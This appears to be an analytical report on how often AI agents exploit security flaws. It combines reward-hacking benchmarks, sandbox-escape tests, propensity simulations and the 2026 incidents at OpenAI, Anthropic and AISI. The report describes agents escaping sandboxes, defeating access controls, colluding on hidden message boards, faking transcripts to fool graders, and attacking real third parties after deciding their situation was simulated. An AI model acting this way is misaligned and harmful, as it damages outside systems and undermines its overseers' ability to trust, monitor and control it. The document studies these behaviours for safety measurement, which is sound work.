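One plausible reason for the difference is that some violations are easier for an agent to recognize. Downloading the official fix is a separate action that an instruction can explicitly forbid. In BaitBench, the shortcut was a pattern in data the agent was allowed to use, and using it raised the score the agent was told to maximize. Crossing most security boundaries also takes a separate action, as the download does, so the lower rates are the better guide, but only for boundaries the agent has been told about.

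### What developers see during training

A developer's own training runs include far more tasks than any benchmark, and nobody planted the loopholes in them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents. The paper reports that agents sought answers through unintended channels, including the platform's files and internal communications. Agents also looked outside the sandbox for existing versions of the software they were supposed to write. After engineers added access controls, one agent tried to get around them and damaged the file system badly enough to shut it down.

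In that last episode, the agent tried to defeat a working control to get an answer, which goes beyond reward hacking. Other failures in the same account, such as an agent crashing a machine with a careless search, were accidents and would not count as exploitation.

Huang and colleagues give no rates, and the system is too large for anyone to guess them from the anecdotes. One production unit runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so behavior that occurred in one sandbox in a million would turn up about three times a day.

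Anthropic measured similar behavior in a later assessment of its own incidents. It used AI classifiers to look for training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes across five models, and 2.4% to 2.7% for the two newest, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The largest group, 42.1% of the cases flagged for Mythos 5, involved the model reasoning that the tests would not check what it was doing.

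Anthropic's figure is far below the 57.1% in BaitBench, mainly because every BaitBench run contained bait, whereas many training episodes presumably offer no useful shortcut. Anthropic's figure is therefore closer to an overall rate than to an attempt rate. It also misses any run in which the model cheated without discussing the rule, and includes cases that aren't cheating for a reward, such as finding an excuse to give up.

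### Why training may produce the habit

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when a grader scores it highly. If an environment leaks the answer, a model that finds the leak can score as high as one that solves the problem. Gui argues that models learned to search for missing answers in this way. The study's results are consistent with that explanation, since the models behaved differently even with the same tools and instructions, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

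*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines reward-seeking over the course of training. A model is reward-seeking when it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it notices it could fake a test result but holds back because a grader would probably catch it. Conversely, a simple program that learned to drive a boat in circles for points was hacking, even though it had no concept of a grader.

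Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from several stages of one training run that had no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

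grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 points, and the model is mostly following the grader. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both the grader and the user, and negative for one that followed the user.

The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed small and fairly flat in comparisons that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, Højmark and colleagues also measured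 an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The variety of training tasks may also matter, because the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment helps only there. *Physics of RL* formalizes this in a toy model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it was very unlikely at the start. If the same holds for real training, developers who broaden it to make agents more useful may also strengthen the habit. In December, van der Weij and colleagues published a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Such measurements could test arguments like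 this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

There is still little evidence for a general trend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's. But the original result also comes from a single training run, so the effect may depend heavily on how a developer trains the model.

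Test results may understate how often a reward-seeking model cheats. If the model behaves well because it expects a grader to notice, it would have a low reward-hacking rate in tests but could have a higher one where it expects no checks.

### From cheating to security exploitation

The best evidence that reward hacking can lead to exploitation comes from an experiment by Anthropic. It used a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agent received a hacking exercise with no honest solution and could reach the answer only by compromising a simulated internal service and then a simulated Hugging Face. The instructions said exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. The researchers made the flaws easy to exploit so the test would measure willingness more than skill.

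Eight production models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5.1, attacked Hugging Face in 0% of runs. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% (error bar about 26% to 52%). Ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the models at 0%, so the extra training most likely caused the difference. Anthropic also suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason some of its production models probe sandbox boundaries more than others in separate tests.

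The 0% for production models is imprecise. If the error bar is a 95% interval, it implies about 50 runs. If each production model also had about 50 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 6% and still be compatible with no attacks. The variant is also an extreme case, because its training was designed to encourage cheating, whereas developers try to remove environments that encourage cheating from ordinary training.

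Gui's transcripts and DeepSeek's account support the connection in a different way, because in both, agents looking for an answer went on to test the sandbox or its access controls. A stuck agent may treat leaked files and weak controls alike as places to look for the answer.

There are good reasons not to equate the two behaviors, though. Loopholes in graders are often not clearly forbidden, and attempts dropped sharply when Ludwig and colleagues named the forbidden sources, which suggests that much of the cheating depended on that ambiguity. Using such a loophole usually takes no extra effort, while a break-in takes many steps and may fail. Exploiting a grader also harms no third party. Developers have trained models extensively to refuse to harm outsiders, but much less clearly to ignore a convenient pattern in a table.

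Two models appear in both BaitBench and Anthropic's simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 76.1% of BaitBench runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69.4%, but neither attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Using the BaitBench rates to predict the attack rates would have overestimated them by a factor of at least ten, even allowing for the uncertainty in the observed rates of zero.

### From a reward-hacking rate to an attempt rate

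The attempt rate can be written as a product:

a = h × g

Among runs with a reachable flaw and a blocked task, h is the share in which the agent tries any kind of cheating. Among those cheating runs, g is the share in which it tries to exploit a security flaw. Since g cannot exceed 1, h is an upper limit on the attempt rate, h × g. The limit is only approximate, because METR saw agents in the OpenAI incident try techniques that did nothing for their own score.

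To give a usable value of h, a benchmark should count attempts, including failed ones, on tasks that are hard or impossible. For a strict count of exploitation, the agent should also have been told that the shortcut was off limits. Ludwig and colleagues' runs with the added instruction come closest to meeting these conditions, with rates of 0.9% to 14.2%, but they cover only three open models and not all the tasks were blocked. BaitBench's rate of 54.0% suggests that h can be much higher when the rule is hard to apply.

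The larger unknown is g, which nobody has measured. If h is 14% and g is between 1% and 100%, the attempt rate is between 0.14% and 14%. The 1% attempt rate in the earlier worked example would require g to be about 7% if h is 14%, or about 2% if h is 54%. Reward-hacking rates are therefore consistent with an attempt rate of 1%, but they don't establish it, and they don't justify putting a figure like 57% directly into the equation.

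These rates are more informative about changes within one family of models. If a developer's new model cheats half as often as its predecessor on the same tasks, the attempt rate has probably fallen too, though it may not have halved, because g can change along with h. Anthropic's variant suggests that training that rewards cheating also makes an agent more likely to use security flaws, so the attempt rate could rise faster than the reward-hacking rate.

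## How often agents cross boundaries in tests

Most reward-hacking tests involve no security boundary, so they can't show how often a cheating agent would attack one. Researchers have built other tests around such boundaries. In a capability test, they tell the agent to break in or break out and measure how often it succeeds. In a propensity test, they give the agent some other task and measure how often it tries to cross a boundary on its own initiative. Capability tests are evidence about the success rate, s, and propensity tests about the attempt rate, a.

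Multiplying an attempt rate from one study by a success rate from another can greatly overestimate how often agents break out if the studies tested different models. Suppose model A tries to break out of its sandbox in 60% of blocked runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, while model B tries in 1% of blocked runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Model A then breaks out in 0.6% of blocked runs and model B in 0.9%. Multiplying A's attempt rate by B's success rate gives 54%, which is 90 times A's actual rate and 60 times B's.

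The calculation can also go wrong with a single model. An agent might often try to exploit an obvious misconfiguration but almost never look for an obscure software bug. Suppose the two kinds of flaw are equally common. The agent tries to exploit the flaw in 20% of runs with a misconfiguration, and 90% of those attempts succeed. It tries in 0.2% of runs with a bug, and 10% of those attempts succeed. The true exploitation rate is about 9% of runs. Multiplying the average attempt rate (10.1%) by the average success rate in a capability test that covers both flaws equally (50%) gives about 5%.

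Some propensity tests, like ImpossibleBench, count only successes, so multiplying their results by a success rate would discount for failure twice.

### What agents can do when told to attack

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent is told to break out of a common type of sandbox. Each task has a known weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its attempts, and a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark within two months of publication.

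AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes a harder test on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no weak path built in for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

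Twelve successes in 12 runs give an exact 95% interval of 74% to 100%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, so its success rate per run started could be lower.

The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network ran automated protection software but that no person or AI system responded to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old software that accumulates in real companies. It is unclear whether the lack of old software made the test easier or harder, since such software often has its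 own weaknesses.

The result also shows how quickly capability figures go out of date. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (exact 95% interval 7% to 65%). Using this figure for s in December would have made an estimate too low for the strongest models, even on a harder network.

These models still fail at some attacks. Irregular, a company that sells security evaluations of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had success rates of 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or the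 samples are small.

### What the capability results imply for the success rate

When somebody orders an attack, switches off the safeguards and allows enough time, s can be close to 1 for the strongest models, even against a well-defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Attempts in ordinary use would usually involve much less effort. An agent that hits an obstacle while filing expenses, for example, is unlikely to spend that long on it. Less effort also affects the success rate. Marchand and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing budget raised it by about the same number of percentage points.

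The value of s could also be higher in ordinary use than in a capability test, where evaluators include difficult flaws. An agent acting on its own initiative chooses when to try, and if it mostly tries when a flaw looks easy to exploit, most of its attempts may work.

Either way, the success rate s can't exceed 1, which limits how much it can raise an estimate. The worked example gave 200 events in a billion runs with s at 0.1, and would give 2,000 with s at 1.

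Capability may have a larger effect through f, the share of runs with a reachable flaw. AISI did not plant a way into its hardest network, but two models found one. If f counts only flaws that an agent could notice and use, it rises whenever a stronger model replaces a weaker one, even if the surrounding software stays the same. In the worked example f was 1%, so it could rise up to a hundredfold.

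### Anthropic's simulations

The most detailed propensity results come from simulations Anthropic published in September 2026, which recreated parts of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI. An AI model acting as an auditor builds each scenario and tries to draw out misbehavior, with no real system at risk.

In one scenario, the agent gets ordinary coding work, such as software engineering, data engineering or running a company's servers, but can't complete it without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent made a concrete, unsanctioned attempt to cross the boundary.

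The other scenario is a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. The count here covers runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Attempted sandbox escape (% of runs) | Severely harmful action in hacking exercise (% of runs) |
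|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 39 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0 | 33 |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its own chart gives Sonnet 4.6 a higher rate.

The hacking exercise used 150 runs. If that is the number per model, the 95% intervals are about 24% to 39% for Opus 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1, so it's unclear which of the two is worse. Mythos 5, at 75% to 88%, is clearly worse than both. If the sandbox test also used 150 runs per model, Mythos 5.1's true rate there could be up to about 2%, even though the observed rate was 0%.

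The sandbox results are the closest published measure of the attempt rate. Every run had a blocked task and a boundary to cross, so f and b were both 1. The results also count failed attempts. The hacking exercise is less suitable because an agent can fake an identity or deceive a person without exploiting its own security flaws.

Even the sandbox results probably overstate the attempt rate in a fixed environment, because the auditor can keep adjusting the pressure during a run. Anthropic gives a similar caution about the hacking exercise and adds that it does not know how often agents face impossible tasks or unclear authorization in deployment.

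These results also don't provide the missing factor g, the share of cheating runs in which the agent tries to exploit a security flaw. Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 69.4% of BaitBench runs and attempted an escape in 70% of runs here. Dividing the second rate by the first puts g slightly above 1, which is impossible for a share. Sampling error could explain the excess, but the more basic problem is that the two rates come from different tasks.

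### Why the two scenarios rank the models differently

Mythos 5.1 has the lowest rate in the sandbox test but the third highest in the hacking exercise. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate in the sandbox test but is in the middle of the range in the exercise. Across these eight models, the rank correlation between the two tests is exactly 0, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). One test's ranking is therefore a poor guide to the other's, although with so few models, some of them nearly tied, the true relationship could be moderately strong in either direction.

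Part of the explanation is probably that the agents interpreted the hacking exercise differently from one another. Anthropic found that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed a belief that the situation was in some way fake. The rate can therefore be written as

harmful runs = (share in which the model concludes the situation is fake) × (share of those in which it causes severe harm)

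Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5 on both factors. The first factor depends on how convincing the simulation is, and a model that correctly recognizes a simulation may not be willing to attack real systems. The rates also may not hold outside tests.

In 24% of its harmful runs (about 20% of all its runs), Mythos 5 treated the infrastructure as real but reasoned that the people or accounts it encountered were bots or actors. These runs should worry an operator more than the rest, because the model was willing to attack infrastructure it took to be real.

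An agent's skill may also affect the results. Even a clumsy attempt to leave a sandbox counts in the test, and making one takes less skill than planting malicious software or breaking into another organization. Newer models generally attempted fewer escapes, but the same trend does not appear in the hacking exercise, possibly because stronger models get further once they decide to attack. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and it cautions against using the simulations to rank models precisely because the results depend on details of the auditor.

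Mythos 5 has attempt rates of 82%, 59% and 0% in three tests built with the same auditing software, one of which simulates an attack on Hugging Face. The attempt rate depends on the task as well as the model, so an estimate for ordinary use needs an average over the blocked tasks that agents encounter there.

### Small changes at the moment of decision

Anthropic also restarted models from the records of real incidents, just before the original model took a harmful step, and checked whether each model went ahead on the next turn. Opus 5 held back in every sample started from the Mythos 5 incident, slightly under half of those from the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost none of those from an incident with an internal research model. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, holding back in roughly 75% to 85% of samples across the three incidents. Each model continued another model's work for only one turn,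 so these figures are not attempt rates for whole runs.

Another of these experiments shows more about what changes the attempt rate. During a hacking exercise, Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic restarted the model from the unchanged record of that exercise, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of samples. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those samples the model only read pages or data. A firm prohibition from the operator lowered the rate to 0%. The published percentages are consistent with 48 samples per condition. If that is the sample size, the true rate after the prohibition could still be as high as about 6%.

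The 69% rate comes from a condition in which nobody had told the agent to stay out, so those attempts count as exploitation only on the broad reading. In the conditions with rates of 23% and 0%, the agent had a clear sign that it was out of bounds. An estimate on the strict reading should use an attempt rate from tests that give such a sign.

Models differ in what evidence they respond to. In Anthropic's experiments with the Mythos 5 incident, clearer evidence that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

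### Tests of OpenAI's models

AISI ran a similar propensity test before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which AI models simulated everything the agent encountered. AISI asked the agent only to complete the exercise, switched off the filters that normally block unsanctioned attacks, and looked for supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

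AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI's conclusion covers a range of tests, while AISI examined one kind of misbehavior in one kind of exercise. GPT-6 Astra is also much better at hacking, so it may complete more attacks even if it is no more likely to start them. OpenAI's tests are probably more relevant to an operator whose agents do ordinary work with explicit restrictions, although OpenAI has an interest in the result.

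One of those tests, listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), checks whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted target it should leave alone, while working on difficult hacking problems. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a clarification of how the test relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a test is built after a known incident, the developer may have trained the model on similar situations. A low failure rate would then be good evidence about those situations but weaker evidence about flaws that nobody anticipated.

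GPT-6 Astra is one of the few models for which the same evaluator has published both an attack rate and a success rate. AISI's tests give an attack rate of 29.2% and a success rate of 100%, but the product, 29.2%, does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would escape from a sandbox. The attack rate is for attacks on simulated outsiders, in a world where an AI model decided how everything responded. The success rate is for an assigned attack on a single network, which typically took almost two days.

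### Routine office tasks

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes experiments in which agents at a simulated company did work unrelated to hacking. They retrieved documents, maintained a backup server and drafted social media posts. Their instructions did not mention security but did include common phrases urging them to work around errors and finish the job.

In each task, the agents got around a security barrier. In the first, the company's wiki denied access to a document, and the agent used a secret key left in the source code to get past the access controls. In the second, security software blocked a file that contained malware, and the agent used an administrator password stored in a script to switch the software off. In the third, two agents smuggled a password past a filter meant to stop leaks.

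The first two cases fit the definition of agent-initiated exploitation well. The agents encountered a working control and used a flaw within their reach to defeat it, without anyone suggesting that they do so. The third case is doubtful because a malicious user had asked for a post containing the password, which gave the agents a forbidden goal even though they devised the method themselves. Irregular nevertheless states that the behavior did not result from adversarial prompting.

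These experiments show that the behavior can occur in office work, but they don't provide a usable value for *a*. Irregular reports it in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no counts in its summary, so the rate could be 5% or 50%. The company also sells evaluations to organizations worried about this problem, which gives it a reason to present striking cases. The earlier comparison of 16 models in simulated workplaces, which found a 24.5% rate of boundary-crossing changes, is a better source for this value.

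Irregular's explanation of why agents cross boundaries is more useful than the rate it reports. It attributes the behavior to unrestricted access to commands, instructions to persist, obstacles that resemble a security puzzle, and pressure between agents. In the wiki case, a lead agent would not accept the access restriction as a reason for failure and kept telling the other agent to try again. Irregular does not separate the effects of these causes, but an operator could by running the same blocked task with and without each one.

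More recent models may behave better in such settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Leaving out an obstacle is not an exploit, but an operator who relies on the agent's own reports will underestimate b, the share of runs with a blocked task.

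## What the 2026 incidents in testing and training show when counted

The tests in the previous section deliberately put an obstacle in the agent's path. Nobody planned the misbehavior in the incidents that came to light in 2026, and the systems that agents broke into were real. Calculating a rate from such an incident requires a numerator, the number of events or runs that went wrong, and a denominator, the number of runs that could have. Both are hard to determine. For example, the rate for the break-ins at Anthropic is about 4 in 100,000 or about 1.5 in 100 million, depending on which runs the denominator includes.

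### OpenAI: one event or 700

The July incident at OpenAI began with ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent proves its attack works by retrieving hidden data. OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on the test on July 7. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside the service that supplied software packages, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

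OpenAI has not disclosed the exact number of agents. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, 0.8% to 3.5% of the runs joined the attack and 1.3% to 6% used the board. The attack range fits the strict reading better, because an agent needed a way out of its sandbox to reach Hugging Face. Posting on the board required only the access that every agent already had, so the board range fits the broad reading.

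Neither range estimates the chance that an agent working alone would break out. METR estimates that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose quickly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. METR found one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but this was rare. So an agent that found the board was very likely to join the attack, and whether it found the board depended on what other agents had already done.

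The 700 runs therefore represent more than one chance event, though they clearly weren't 700 independent ones. METR found that other agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and that the founder of the main board did not know about it. According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes on July 9. The communication and the break-out thus each started separately at least twice in the same batch of runs. The number of agents that would have found a way on their own may be much higher, but nobody can tell, because later agents could copy a working method once it was on the board.

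The July attack also had predecessors. OpenAI's technical report describes at least four episodes in which agents exploited flaws in the company's own infrastructure:

- On May 26, agents in training used a flaw in the package service to get online.
- On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service, and kept them until heavy agent activity brought it down on July 4.
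- From July 8, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, agents found new flaws in it and went on to attack Hugging Face.
- On July 19, agents gained control of a research cluster. Some of them ran a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

These episodes were connected. Agents passed techniques to one another, and OpenAI had trained the model behind the July attack while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to that model, in some cases because the probing had earned a reward. It is therefore reasonable to count one chain of events with at least four episodes, the largest of which involved about 700 runs.

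OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But there were four episodes in eight weeks, which suggests that such events were not rare, at least for that family of models in that environment.

OpenAI's data also show how much blocked tasks matter. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. This comparison counts tasks instead of runs, and an agent that can't solve its task keeps working longer, which gives it more time to find the board by chance. Even so, a factor of 47 is strong evidence that an estimate should treat runs with a blocked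 task separately from runs without one.

The count of agents depends on their transcripts, some of which the agents tampered with. METR found faked tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments meant to fool an automated grader that the agents wrongly believed would read the transcripts. These fakes probably did not distort the totals much, but more skillful ones would have been harder to find.

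A company can detect an event several times before it counts it, as OpenAI did here. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. The July 4 outage led to a security investigation, but its leaders did not understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it and about eight weeks after agents first got online through a flaw.

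### Anthropic: the same break-ins over three denominators

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have obtained internet access, and within a day it had found six that broke into real systems:

- Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
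- One run of Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed in about an hour.
- One run of an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

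Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and agents that other agents had launched. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

| Denominator | Size | Runs with a break-in | Rate per million | 95% interval |
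|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 141,006 | 6 | 43 | 16 to 93 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.76 | 0.31 to 1.6 |
| All transcripts in the larger search | 481 million | 7 | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.030 |

The January run is missing from the first row because it was not among the 141,006. The rate falls by a factor of about 2,900 from the first row to the last, almost entirely because the denominator grows.

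The right denominator depends on which part of the equation p = f × b × a × s is being estimated. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts gives something close to p itself, for this one kind of event and Anthropic's own mix of training and testing. It is the right figure for predicting how many such break-ins the next 481 million transcripts would contain if the mix, the models and the security stay the same. It is a poor guide to how agents behave when they have an opportunity, because in most of those transcripts the agent presumably had no open connection, no assignment to hack anything or no obstacle to get around.

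The attempt and success rates should be calculated only from runs with both a reachable flaw and a blocked task, which here means tests in which the connection was live by mistake and the agent could not reach its intended target. The 141,006 runs come closest to that set, but they include many that do not qualify. If only 100 of them did, the six break-ins would give a rate of 6%, and if only 20 did, 30%. The figure of 43 per million is therefore best read as a lower limit on a × s for hacking tests, and the true value is probably much higher.

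The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they treat every run as independent. Four of the runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting the three incidents in the first review instead of the six runs gives 21 per million, with an interval of about 4 to 62.

How many incidents the search missed matters less than the choice of denominator. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. If those were a random sample, the exact 95% interval for its recall would be 40% to 100%, but they are not, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it ran the search. Another reason to doubt the search's recall is that when Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. But even if recall were only 40%, the expected total would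 be 10 incidents instead of four. That is a factor of 2.5, while the denominators differ by a factor of 2,900.

The severity threshold has a larger effect. The search was for agents that had reached the internet and done serious harm there, so it would not have counted an agent that exploited a flaw inside its sandbox to read a hidden answer. Anthropic's classifiers had flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes for knowingly acting against a constraint, which is one to three million times the rate in the table's last row. The two samples differ, and most of the flagged episodes may not have involved a security flaw. Still, there could have been a very large number of less severe events even if there were "no others of similar severity".

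On the strict reading, Anthropic's count is still zero. If the search would have caught every severe break-out, the rule of three puts the rate of such break-outs below about 6 per billion transcripts. That limit does not apply to other developers, since OpenAI had several episodes that count under the strict reading in eight weeks. Anthropic's agents may have been less inclined to break out, or their sandboxes may have had fewer flaws within reach, but the count is not enough to tell which.

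### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real.

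By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behavior showed two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

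The evidence for the new view is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, and never reconsidered. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from that run one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of its internal activity also supported the new view, though Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

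The other two models fit the diagnosis less well. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. The research model tested at length whether its connection was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica of the internet. When Anthropic restarted that model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most samples, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The suggestion in July that newer models behave better rested on one run of one model, so this result removes much of its support.

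The September view deserves more weight because it draws on experiments as well as the models' own explanations, and because it is less flattering to the company that published it. But it does not make the July view wrong. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In the equation, the misconfiguration raised f, the share of runs with a reachable flaw, while biased reasoning and recklessness raised a, the attempt rate. A break-in requires both a reachable flaw and an attempt, so an operator who fixes only the network should expect fewer incidents, but the same behavior the next time a flaw is reachable.

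Even with the change of view, the incidents count only under the broad reading, because the models did not defeat a control. But the change does show that the strict reading combines two separate questions: whether a control was in force, and whether the agent could tell that its actions were out of bounds. Mythos 5 had ample evidence that its actions were out of bounds, but no control blocked them. An incident record should therefore answer each question separately.

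### AISI: ten runs that influenced one another

The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute has the clearest denominator of all. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models, to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, which is 8.2% (95% interval about 4% to 15%). AISI cataloged 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The split by run follows by subtraction:

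| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would have given Mythos 5 at least nine of the ten runs split between it and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time.

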